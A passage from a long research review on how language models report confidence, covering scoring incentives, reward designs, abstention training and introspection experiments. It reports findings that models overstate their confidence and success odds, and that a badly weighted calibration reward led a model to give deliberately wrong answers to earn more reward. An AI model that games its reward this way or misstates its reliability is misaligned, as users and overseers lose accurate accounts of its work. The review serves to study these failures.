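| 3 | 75% | −0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −2.0 |

An examiner who wants a threshold of *t* can set the penalty at *t* ÷ (1 − *t*). The 2025 preprint gives this formula but lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%. The correct penalty is 3 (0.75 ÷ 0.25), which the published version uses. A penalty of 2 gives a threshold of about 67%.

Kalai and colleagues also showed how accuracy scores can discourage developers from adopting a remedy. They had four leading models from late 2025 answer each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. When wrong answers carried no penalty, this method lowered all four models' scores, with Gemini 3 Pro's falling from 0.71 to 0.61. When each wrong answer lost a point, it raised all four scores, with GPT-5's rising from 0.05 to 0.28. The researchers did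 not tell the models about the penalty, so the comparison does not show how models respond to a penalty stated in a prompt.

The argument shows that accuracy tests favour guessing, but not how much of today's overclaiming they cause. Tests affect a model only through the developers who choose what to train and release, and developers also care about user complaints. The argument also concerns whether a model answers, not how sure it claims to be, since a student who guesses at every question can still say afterwards which answers were guesses.

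### Where the wrong answers come from

Kalai and colleagues trace the errors themselves to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They prove that a well-calibrated model will produce some falsehoods after this stage even if the text contains none. The proof relies on a link between producing statements and recognising valid ones. Suppose someone uses the model's probabilities to sort a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half random errors. Leaving out some small correction terms, the result is:

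share of false statements produced ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly

Sorting is easy where there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. In the paper's idealised case, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

This is a lack of knowledge about the world, which is different from a lack of self-knowledge. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement was a sign that the model was guessing, but no single reply showed this. So a model can lack a fact and still contain information about that gap, in the way it spreads its probability over many possible answers. Replying with only a date is then a readout failure, because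 the reply leaves that information out, and right-or-wrong scoring gives developers no reason to correct it.

### What correctness training does to confidence

If a model states a percentage beside its answer, a reward for correctness alone is the same whether it says 60% or 100%. Such a reward does, however, sharpen the probabilities with which the model chooses its answers, as preference training can. Suppose again that answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. If the model gives A with probability *q*, its average reward is:

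0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*

This is highest when *q* is 1, so training pushes the model towards always answering A. Likelihood training instead shows the model the right answers and adjusts it to make them as probable as possible. Its average loss is −0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *q* is 0.6. The model therefore ends up with a probability that matches its accuracy, rather than the near certainty that correctness training produces. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) makes a similar argument in general form and describes overconfidence as a structural consequence of correctness rewards.

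Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared these kinds of training on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using the same data from seven sets of tasks. They trained one copy on likelihood, another on correctness with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and a third on pairs of better and worse answers with direct preference optimisation (DPO). They measured confidence by the probability the model gave to its chosen option, or to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct.

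| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Likelihood | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Correctness reward (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The discrimination score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

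Likelihood training clearly did best. The correctness reward slightly reduced calibration error, largely because accuracy rose, and barely changed how well confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. These results conflict with Xie and colleagues' conclusion that reward training made confidence less reliable. The original model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment is better evidence that likelihood training repairs calibration than that correctness rewards damage it. The DPO comparison is also less informative than it looks, because the "worse" answer in each pair was blank for the maths and trivia tasks, so the model had no wrong answers to learn from.

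The original model's confidence was too extreme in both directions. When the researchers sorted its trivia answers into tenths by confidence, the model was almost 0% confident in the lowest tenth, but 17% of those answers were right. It was almost 100% confident in the fifth-lowest tenth, but only 45% were right. After likelihood training, its confidence in the fifth-lowest tenth was 46%, and 44% of those answers were right.

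*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning barely changed confidence. The models trained this way were about 3% more accurate than those trained on likelihood, but their confidence stayed clustered near 100%.

Stronger evidence of harm comes from a model that had only been pretrained. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two-thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. Correctness training raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the calibration error of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other sets of questions, accuracy hardly changed, but calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

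After correctness training, the model's calibration error matched its share of wrong answers, both on HotpotQA (37%) and elsewhere (46%), as we would expect if it claimed to be 100% sure nearly every time. The model was already overconfident before training, and training also removed what little information its percentages had contained, lowering its discrimination score from 0.54 to 0.50. The training did not reward high percentages, since the model only had to state its confidence in the tests afterwards.

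### When the algorithm is at fault

Some overconfidence comes from the training algorithm, whatever the reward. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict the chance that disturbing a particular gene would strongly affect a cell. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which should favour honest predictions, rather than a score for correctness. Calibration error was still 0.29 with GRPO, but it was 0.04 or less with two other algorithms and with a version of GRPO that omitted one step. Accuracy was almost the same in every case.

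In GRPO, a model makes a group of attempts at each question, and each attempt gets credit according to how far its reward exceeds the group's average. GRPO then divides this credit by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which causes the distortion. Suppose the true chance of an effect is 80% and the model's three attempts predict 70%, 80% and 90%. Before this division, their credits averaged over the possible outcomes are −0.002, 0.023 and −0.021, so training favours the accurate 80%. But the rewards are much more spread out when the effect doesn't occur, which is also when the 90% prediction does worst. Both standard deviations are below 1, so dividing by them enlarges every credit, but it enlarges credits more when the effect occurs. The 90% prediction's loss when the effect doesn't occur roughly doubles, while its gain when the effect does occur grows about tenfold. The average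 credits become −0.78, 0.08 and 0.70, so training now favours 90%. The distortion grows as the predictions become more extreme.

This problem arises when identical questions can have different outcomes, as in biology experiments, so it may not affect maths problems in the same way. It also does not fully explain why models trained on correctness are overconfident. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) left out the division step and compared eight rewards that should not encourage deliberate errors. The reward for correctness alone still tended to produce the most overconfident models.

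### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues then added a second part to the reward. The model states a confidence *c* between 0 and 1 with each answer, and loses the square of the distance between *c* and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

reward = result − (*c* − result)²

If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the average reward is:

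*p* − *p*(1 − *c*)² − (1 − *p*)*c*² = *p*² − (*c* − *p*)²

The last term is zero only when *c* equals *p*, so honest confidence gets the highest average reward. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 if the model states 60% confidence, 0.27 if it states 90% and 0.20 if it states 100%. The other term, *p*², is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model also gets a higher average reward by giving its best answer.

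On HotpotQA, calibration error was 0.03 after training with this reward and 0.37 after training on correctness alone, with nearly the same accuracy (62.1% against 63.0%). On maths problems, the reward reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10. On the six sets of questions outside the HotpotQA training, the error was 0.21 instead of 0.46, so the improvement carried over to new subjects, but the model was still far from well calibrated there.

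Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used a logarithmic reward, ln *c* for a right answer and ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one. Its average is also highest when *c* equals *p*, but it penalizes near-certain errors much more. A wrong answer stated at 99% loses 4.6 points, compared with less than 1 under the squared-error term. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on trivia questions. The model answered first, and training adjusted only the confidence it then stated. Calibration improved substantially, and the improvement extended to tasks the model had not been trained on.

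### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

When the reward is for calibration alone, keeping the answers fixed prevents a model from earning full reward by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under squared error, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated at 60% confidence, loses 0.24 on average, while a deliberate error stated at 0% loses nothing. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on four sets of questions with squared error alone and let its answers change, and its accuracy fell almost to zero on all four. The logarithmic reward had the same effect.

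A reward for correctness removes the temptation only if it is large enough compared with the calibration term. If the squared error counts double, the average reward for an honest answer is:

*p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = *p*(2*p* − 1)

This is negative when *p* is below 50%. A model with a 40% chance of being right loses 0.08 on average by trying, so it gets more reward by being wrong on purpose. Tan and colleagues prove that the squared-error reward avoids this problem as long as its weight is at most 1, the weight Damani and colleagues used.

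Compared with training on correctness alone, the double weight lowered accuracy on a modified version of HotpotQA from 63% to 53% on the easiest questions and from 21% to 10% on the hardest. The larger relative loss on hard questions fits the theory. Results on maths problems were less predictable. Accuracy fell almost to zero on one set and barely changed on another, even though the model got only about a third of the hardest problems there right. Training doesn't always lead a model to make deliberate errors, even when a badly designed reward makes them score higher.

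Some models ended up replying "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Many of these replies would have understated what the model could do, since the same model answered about a fifth of the hardest HotpotQA questions correctly after training on correctness alone. Rewards can therefore produce a model's "I don't know" as much as its overclaiming, though a user would probably take the reply for modesty.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

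Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, applied the penalty rule in training, without asking for percentages. Under their method, called Reinforced Hesitation, a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer receives a fixed penalty. They first trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%, and the models abstained on 5–10% of the easier puzzles and 60–95% of the harder ones.

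The method also worked on difficult maths problems with Qwen3.5-4B, though less cleanly. A penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25%, while right answers fell by only about one percentage point. So most of the answers the model withheld would have been wrong. Abstaining at random would have removed mainly right answers, because the model got nearly nine in ten problems right to begin with.

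With a penalty of 10, wrong answers fell to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems. Random abstention at that rate would have left about 7.5% wrong, so the model was again abstaining more often on problems it would have got wrong. It also skipped many problems it could have solved. That is reasonable with this penalty, since answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 91%. Under this scoring, the model averaged 0.35 points per problem, compared with −0.25 for the model trained without a penalty.

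Too high a penalty can make a model stop answering. On the logic puzzles, the model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained every time. Once a model always abstains, every attempt earns the same score, so training has no better attempts to reinforce.

Each of these models learned a single level of caution. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model with penalties that varied from prompt to prompt, it became only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) found a similar problem in OLMo 3 7B. After training with two stated thresholds, the model did not consistently follow others, and it stopped abstaining when Moon added one line to the prompt. Training with four thresholds made it answer less often as the threshold rose, but it still failed a test that Moon had specified in advance. A model can evidently learn to abstain in the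 situations it trained on without learning to compare its chance of being right with a threshold.

### Did training reveal the knowledge or create it?

A model that reports its errors after retraining may not have been able to detect them before. Mohamadi and colleagues come close to concluding that it could, describing the lack of abstention as an ingrained behaviour rather than a missing capability. They point to the model trained on puzzles with a penalty of 10. After about 80 training steps, it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles. By step 300 that had fallen to 10%, but the model still abstained on more than 95% of the harder ones.

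This shows that the model learned to tell the puzzles apart, but not that it could do so before training. It received a score for every attempt at thousands of puzzles, and the harder ones look more complicated on the page. It could have learned from those scores that complicated puzzles usually lead to a penalty. Similarly, a stroke patient might learn from many failures to refuse two-handed tasks without feeling that the arm is paralysed.

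Measurements of the model before retraining provide better evidence. In Bani-Harouni and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3-8B's stated confidence had a discrimination score of only 0.59 at that stage. The probability it assigned to the words of its answer scored 0.78, and the agreement among its repeated answers scored 0.82. These two measures therefore contained much more information about the model's errors than its stated percentages did, and retraining could have enabled the model to use some of that information in its reports.

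Damani and colleagues' results allow a fuller comparison. For the model trained on correctness alone, they tried to predict errors in three other ways. One was a probe, a simple formula fitted to the model's internal activity, and another was the average probability of the words in its answer. They also trained a second language model to judge whether each answer was right. These are the discrimination scores:

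| Source of the confidence | HotpotQA | Six other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the correctness-trained model | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probe of that model's activity | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Second model judging its answers | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the words in its answers | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Stated by the model trained with the confidence reward | 0.69 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, the confidence reward may not have created any new ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, since the correctness-trained model's answer probabilities already separated them slightly better than the new stated confidence did. On the other datasets, the new stated confidence did better than all the alternatives, which suggests that training added something. It may have added a habit of checking, since the model learned to write an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a percentage and could discover weaknesses in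 its answer while doing so. But the two models gave different answers, and right and wrong may be easier to tell apart in one set of answers than in the other. A better probe might also have found more information in the correctness-trained model.

A more decisive experiment would keep the answers the same. Researchers would first collect a model's answers and fit a probe to its internal activity on some subjects, then test the probe on others. Next, they would retrain the model with a confidence reward and ask it to rate its old answers on the test subjects. Finally, they would fit a new probe to the retrained model while it read those answers.

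Suppose the original model's stated confidence has a discrimination score of 0.55 and the first probe scores 0.80. If the retrained model's stated confidence scores 0.78, training could have achieved this just by connecting an existing signal to the stated confidence. If the retrained model's stated confidence and the new probe both score 0.90, training has probably built or strengthened a signal, although the first probe may have missed part of what was already there.

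The experiment would also need an outside model, which would learn from a record of the first model's successes and failures and then predict, from the questions alone, which new ones the first model would get wrong. If it predicted these errors as well as the retrained model did, retraining might only have taught the retrained model which questions are hard. In Damani and colleagues' study, the second model came close on HotpotQA, with 0.66 against 0.69. But it started from the same pretrained model and could read the answers, so it was not really an outside model.

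Failed retraining is no more conclusive than success. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this kind of reinforcement learning uses only the confidence values that the model produces during training. If a model always reports 95% or 100%, training can't reward it for reporting 40%. An accurate signal inside the model could then go unused, even with a well-designed reward. Likelihood training avoids this problem by supplying the correct reports directly, so researchers should try it before concluding that a model has no signal.

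## How much do language models know about their own abilities and errors?

Retraining can teach a model to report its errors better, but most people use models as developers released them. In recent tests, these models' stated confidence was too high on average and often a poor guide to which answers were wrong. Training that rewards a confident manner could cause this. Even without such rewards, a model could produce the same pattern if it estimates imprecisely how likely each answer is to be right.

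### How noise produces overconfidence

Michael and colleagues found that confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%, but the gap depended heavily on difficulty. On logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 86%, but it got 36% right. On science questions, its stated confidence averaged 92%, and it got 97% right.

Logic puzzles and science questions differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also wrote a test called LifeEval, in which they could change the difficulty alone. They give the model a person's sex and an age that the person has reached. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and estimates the chance that this guess is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The actual chance comes from official life tables. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the actual chance was 9.6%.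 For the 20-year range, the models were underconfident, averaging 80.5% when the actual chance was 92.0%.

An imprecise estimate is enough to produce this pattern, as it can be in people. Suppose a model has only a rough indication of how hard each question is. Its most accurate estimate will then be a compromise between that indication and its usual success rate. On average:

stated confidence = usual success rate + *w* × (true chance − usual success rate)

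The weight *w* is 1 if the indication is exact and 0 if it is worthless. If the model usually gets 70% of questions right and *w* is 0.5, its stated confidence is 50% on a question where its true chance is 30%, and 80% on a question where its true chance is 90%. It is 20 points overconfident on the hard question and 10 points underconfident on the easy one. These errors cancel out over its usual mix of questions, but a test of mostly hard questions will make the model look overconfident overall.

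The LifeEval averages for the shortest and longest ranges fit a weight of about 0.56 and a usual success rate of 66%, but the actual chance of success over the whole test averaged about 53%. Noise therefore explains why the models' confidence varied too little with difficulty, but not why it was too high overall. The models may have carried over an expectation from easier questions, or training may have raised their confidence in general.

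Some models hardly adjusted their confidence to the difficulty of the question. Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, averaged about 80% however hard the question was. The correlation between stated confidence and actual chance averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. Several of the reasoning models seem to have remembered the life tables, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no sign of this, and its confidence still followed the difficulty closely.

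However, LifeEval tests self-knowledge only indirectly. The chance that a 25-year-old man will die within five years of his 78th birthday is a fact about people, so a model could state it correctly without any information about its own reliability.

### Predicting success before starting

A more direct test is to ask a model whether it can do a task and then let it try. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) did this with terminal tasks, in which a model types commands to a computer to repair software, process data or set up a server. Barkan and colleagues had already found that models overestimate their success. The new study compared GLM-5.2, a very large open model, with two small ones, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained further on terminal tasks. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone, then attempted the task up to 32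 times.

In this table, the predicted rate is the actual rate plus the overconfidence that the researchers reported.

| Model | Benchmark | Predicted success | Actual success | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Easier | 86% | 73% | 13 points |
| Tmax-9B | Easier | 77% | 55% | 22 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Easier | 80% | 42% | 38 points |
| GLM-5.2 | Harder | 77% | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | Harder | 56% | 32% | 24 points |
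| Qwen3.5-9B | Harder | 63% | 22% | 41 points |

On the harder benchmark, predictions fell slightly less than success did, as the noise explanation implies. But this added only two or three points to gaps that were already large. The formula above fits the results on both benchmarks only if the usual success rate is more than 100% for all three models, which is impossible, so something besides noise must have raised their predictions.

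The models may have been judging the task rather than themselves. On the easier benchmark, their predictions were all between 77% and 86%, while their success rates ranged from 42% to 73%. On a task involving web server authentication, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. If Qwen3.5-9B was estimating how a capable programmer or a larger model would do, its prediction could be far too high even without any incentive to exaggerate. But Qwen3.5-9B wasn't always wrong about its limits. On another task it predicted 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times.

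The predictions were not very useful for choosing tasks either. Suvarna and colleagues scored them by the average squared difference between the prediction and the result, so lower is better. On the easier benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 and the small models scored about 0.30 and 0.40. Predicting each model's average success rate for every task would have scored about 0.20 for GLM-5.2 and 0.25 for each small model.

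Models might do better at recognising errors after finishing. To test this, the researchers gave each model the logs of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at the same task, had it rate how likely each attempt was to have succeeded, and took the attempt with the highest rating. On the easier benchmark, a random choice would have been a success 42.0% of the time, and a perfect judge would have reached 85.0%. Qwen3.5-9B reached 54.2%, so it could recognise some of its own successes, but GLM-5.2 reached 64.6% from the same logs. Any advantage Qwen3.5-9B had from judging its own attempts was evidently too small to make up for its weaker judgement, although the logs left out the private reasoning it had written while working.

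### Confidence on misleading questions

In some tests, models are more confident when they are wrong. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three short answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The models had to match each answer to its writer, who was a 17-year-old boy, a 28-year-old woman or a 45-year-old man. The boy wrote formally and cautiously, while the man wrote mostly about ice hockey tickets.

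When Lee gave no information about where the answers came from, DeepSeek V4 got 23% of the matches right, less than the third expected from random guessing, with an average confidence of 88%. Claude Fable 5 got 94% right with an average confidence of only 67%. It was also the only model detectably more confident when it was right, though the correlation was weak (0.12). The correlation was close to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, and negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.14), Grok 4.5 (−0.21) and GPT-4o (−0.27).

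These results don't show that the models' confidence is useless in general. Lee chose the three texts because their style was misleading. If formal writing usually comes from older people, a model that has learned this should be confident that an adult wrote a formal text. It will usually be right, but on these texts it will be confidently wrong. Lee ran more than a thousand sessions, but they all used the same three texts, so the repetition provides little evidence about other questions. Most of the models also kept their confidence within a narrow range, so there was little variation in confidence to correlate with accuracy. Michael and colleagues, who used thousands of questions, found a strong positive relationship between confidence and accuracy.

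Lee also revealed the right matches and asked the models to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 used a word such as "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model, although it had been the least accurate. This self-criticism is poor evidence of self-knowledge, because once DeepSeek V4 had the right answers, it could have inferred a likely cause of its mistakes from the texts, as an outsider could.

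### Comparing a model's answers with its own probabilities

None of these tests shows whether a model lacked information about its errors or had it and left it out of the report. To find out, researchers have to compare the model's reports with measurements of the model itself.

A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, and normally assigns a higher one to a grammatical sentence than to an almost identical ungrammatical one. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared these preferences in 21 open models with the models' answers to direct questions, such as which of two sentences was better English.

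If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should match its own preferences better than they match another model's. But similar models agree with each other anyway, so a model's answers could match its own preferences best even without privileged access, because it is more similar to itself than to any other model. The fairest comparison is therefore with a nearly identical model, such as one trained the same way from a different random starting point.

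The models answered most of the grammar questions correctly. But each model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model, and the correlation never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. Song and colleagues also found no privileged access when they asked models to choose the next word of a text, even when the text was nonsense and neither choice was correct. The result was the same when they looked only at the larger models.

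The experiment shows that models don't rely on privileged access to their own probabilities when they answer questions about grammar. It doesn't show that they couldn't report those probabilities if asked, because the questions were about English. A sentence can be improbable just because it contains a rare word, so a model may judge grammar better by ignoring its probabilities. Although the model has these probabilities and uses them to produce text, ignoring them here isn't necessarily a readout failure.

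Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger closed models might do better. Only one model family in their study, at 7 and 13 billion parameters, included copies trained from different starting points. Binder and colleagues had earlier found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than another model could, but only after being trained to do so. Song and colleagues think differences between the models could explain that result.

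### A trace that models do not report

Developers often compress a model through quantisation, which means storing its numbers less precisely, with 8 or 4 bits each instead of 16. This saves memory but can make the model less capable. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) treated quantisation as a counterpart to brain damage and asked four models whether anything was wrong with them, whether they were quantised and how many bits they used.

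The 8-bit versions gave much the same answers as the originals. Some of the 4-bit versions answered differently, but the changes depended on the model and the compression method, and did not amount to accurate reports. The researchers then showed the models some of their own generated text, as doctors show patients a video of their attempts to move, but this did not help.

To test whether a model's internal activity contains information about which version is running, Izawa and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the activity of the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions as they read the same prompts. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The classifier was almost always right from the first compressed layer through the middle of the network, and its accuracy stayed above 80% in the later layers. But a classifier that had to identify the version from its written output was right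 less than 40% of the time.

The models therefore fail to read out their internal activity, but they failed to learn from their own text mostly because it contained almost no trace of the compression. After training, models that could compare three texts picked out the 4-bit one more than 85% of the time, but they remained close to chance when they saw a single text.

However, the term "readout failure" may overstate the information available to an individual model. The classifier learned from labelled examples of all three versions, whereas a model that has only ever run at 4 bits has nothing to compare its activity with. A stroke patient, by contrast, has a lifetime's experience of an arm that worked.

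Izawa and colleagues next trained a small add-on, shared by all three versions of a model, to report the number of bits. It soon answered perfectly, even when they reworded the question. But it failed on versions they had compressed by other methods, reporting 16 bits for all the 8-bit ones. Training also made the uncompressed models more likely to call themselves quantised or abnormal. The add-on had learned to label particular patterns of activity without learning to detect impairment. So when retraining makes a model's self-reports accurate, researchers still have to check whether they are also accurate for faults it wasn't trained on.

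### From confidence to abstention

The number of bits is little help in judging whether a particular answer is wrong. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied whether models use their confidence in individual answers when they abstain. Their four-phase experiment used 1,000 factual questions, which they turned into multiple-choice questions with four options.

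In the first phase, the models had to answer. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to the option it chose, and rescaled these probabilities to fit the model's accuracy on other questions. They also showed each model its answer and had it rate the chance that the answer was right, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o chose it 56.6% of the time, more often when its confidence in the first phase had been low. Confidence was a much better predictor of abstention than the question's difficulty, its subject matter or how easily a search of Wikipedia found relevant text. The ratings in words were less accurate than the probabilities, but they helped to predict abstention in all four models even after the researchers controlled for the probabilities.

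The third phase tested whether changing a model's confidence changes how often it abstains. The researchers used Gemma 3 27B because they could change its internal activity. They averaged its activity on 25 questions where it strongly favoured its answer over abstaining, then subtracted its average activity on 25 questions where it favoured its answer only weakly. Without any intervention, the model abstained on 28.2% of new questions. Adding the difference to its activity lowered this to 7.0% at the strongest setting, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%.

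This is clear evidence that the activity controls abstention, but it may not represent confidence alone. The researchers selected the questions partly by how little probability the model gave to the fifth option, so the difference in activity may partly reflect a tendency to choose or avoid that option. Their statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but the measure of that shift also included the probability of abstaining. A better test would compute the difference from activity in the first phase, when the model could not abstain.

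In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it abstained about half the time at a threshold of 46%. Gemma 3 27B hardly responded to the threshold until the researchers reworded the instruction.

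A model can base its abstentions on confidence and still be poor at withholding its errors. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer all of them. When it could abstain, it skipped more than half and got 69.1% of the rest right. Abstaining at random would have left its accuracy at 63.7%, so choosing which questions to skip raised it by about five points.

GPT-4o did not fully use the information it had. Its answer probabilities had a discrimination score of 0.90, and it would have avoided many more errors by answering only the questions where those probabilities were highest. This is a partial readout failure, though the instructions may have contributed by falsely warning that some questions might have no correct option.

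Gemma 3 27B's main problem was that its internal confidence was a weak guide to whether its answers were right. A classifier fitted to the model's activity just before it answered could predict much of the variation in both its answer probabilities and the ratings it gave in words. This activity contained more information about the model's confidence than either measure alone, but it distinguished right answers from wrong ones with a score of only 0.59, about the same as the 0.62 for the answer probabilities. Even if the model had fully reported its internal confidence, the report would have missed many errors.

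A more sophisticated classifier, or a test that let Gemma 3 27B reason in writing before answering, might have found a stronger signal.

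## Do models admit more when errors cost more or admission costs less?

A model that answers when it should abstain may be overconfident, or it may be uncertain and answer anyway. Researchers can try to separate these faults by recording whether the model's answers are right, how much confidence it reports, and whether it answers when it is free to abstain. They then change the penalty for errors or abstentions and see whether the model's choices change.

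Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3. Answering then scores better on average than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 75%. Two models each get 60% of a set of questions right, and neither can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Both answer every question, so they average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points per question, whereas abstaining every time would have scored 0.

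One of them states 90% confidence each time. If that figure were accurate, the model would average 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so its decision to answer is reasonable but its estimate is wrong. The other states 60%, which is accurate and implies a loss, but it answers anyway, so it is not acting on its estimate.

Varying the penalty for wrong answers can show which confidence estimate a model acts on. If a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns none, a model acting on a 90% estimate should stop answering once the penalty passes 9 points, and one acting on a 60% estimate should stop once it passes 1.5. A model that states 60% confidence and still answers at a penalty of 100 is ignoring either its stated confidence or the penalty.

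This diagnosis takes the stated confidence at face value, although a stated 90% could itself be a biased report.

### Sensible decisions based on inflated estimates

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered Llama, GPT and Claude models series of nine contracts to write short Python programs. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its program passed the tests and lost $1 if it failed. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it learned the result before the next offer. The researchers ran 512 series. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

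All the models overestimated their chances of success, even after repeated failures. But for each model, the researchers could find a cutoff in stated confidence that correctly predicted nearly all its decisions. They concluded that the models chose roughly rationally, given their overly optimistic estimates. On this evidence, the models resemble the one that states 90% confidence and answers.

Some models learned to be more careful. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. It accepted fewer mostly because it had started to require a higher stated confidence before accepting. Its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate, and it became no better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit.

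"Roughly rational" is a weaker finding than it sounds. Barkan and colleagues fitted the cutoffs to the models' own decisions, and then calculated how much each model would have to value money for its cutoff to make sense. If *p* is the cutoff, accepting and declining are equally good when:

*p* × value of the dollar gained = (1 − *p*) × value of the dollar lost

Some pair of positive values satisfies this equation for any cutoff between 0% and 100%. With a cutoff of 80%, for example, losing a dollar must matter four times as much as gaining one. Every model was therefore bound to pass the researchers' further check, that it preferred more money to less. The researchers interpret cutoffs above 50% as aversion to risk, but their instructions also told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about, which alone could explain such cutoffs.

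The models also wrote their percentage just before their decision, in the same reply. A model that has just written "35%" may decline because declining is the natural continuation of the text, even if the number doesn't reflect a lasting estimate that guides its behaviour elsewhere. The stakes were always $1, so the experiment cannot show whether a larger penalty would have raised the cutoff.

In two other experiments in the paper, the researchers tried to encourage honest estimates. Before asking for predictions on 1,140 programming tasks, they warned the models that failing after a prediction of success would be "a very costly mistake". Every model still overestimated its success. In the other experiment, ten models repaired faults in real software, and the researchers said they were judging the accuracy of the estimates, not success at the task. A low estimate should therefore not have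 counted against the models, but all ten were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Neither experiment included a version without the instruction, so the instructions may have reduced overconfidence a little, but they didn't eliminate it.

### Penalties that hardly changed abstention

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for wrong answers, using a test called RiskEval. They gave ten models graduate-level science questions, school maths problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test across many subjects. A right answer earned 1 point and abstaining earned 0. The penalty for a wrong answer ranged from 0.1 to 100 points, so the confidence needed to justify answering rose from 9% to 99%.

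The models abstained at nearly the same rate across this range. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, which is appropriate because the penalty for an error doesn't affect the chance of making one. This also means the models weren't claiming more confidence to justify answering when the penalty was high. Instructing them to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

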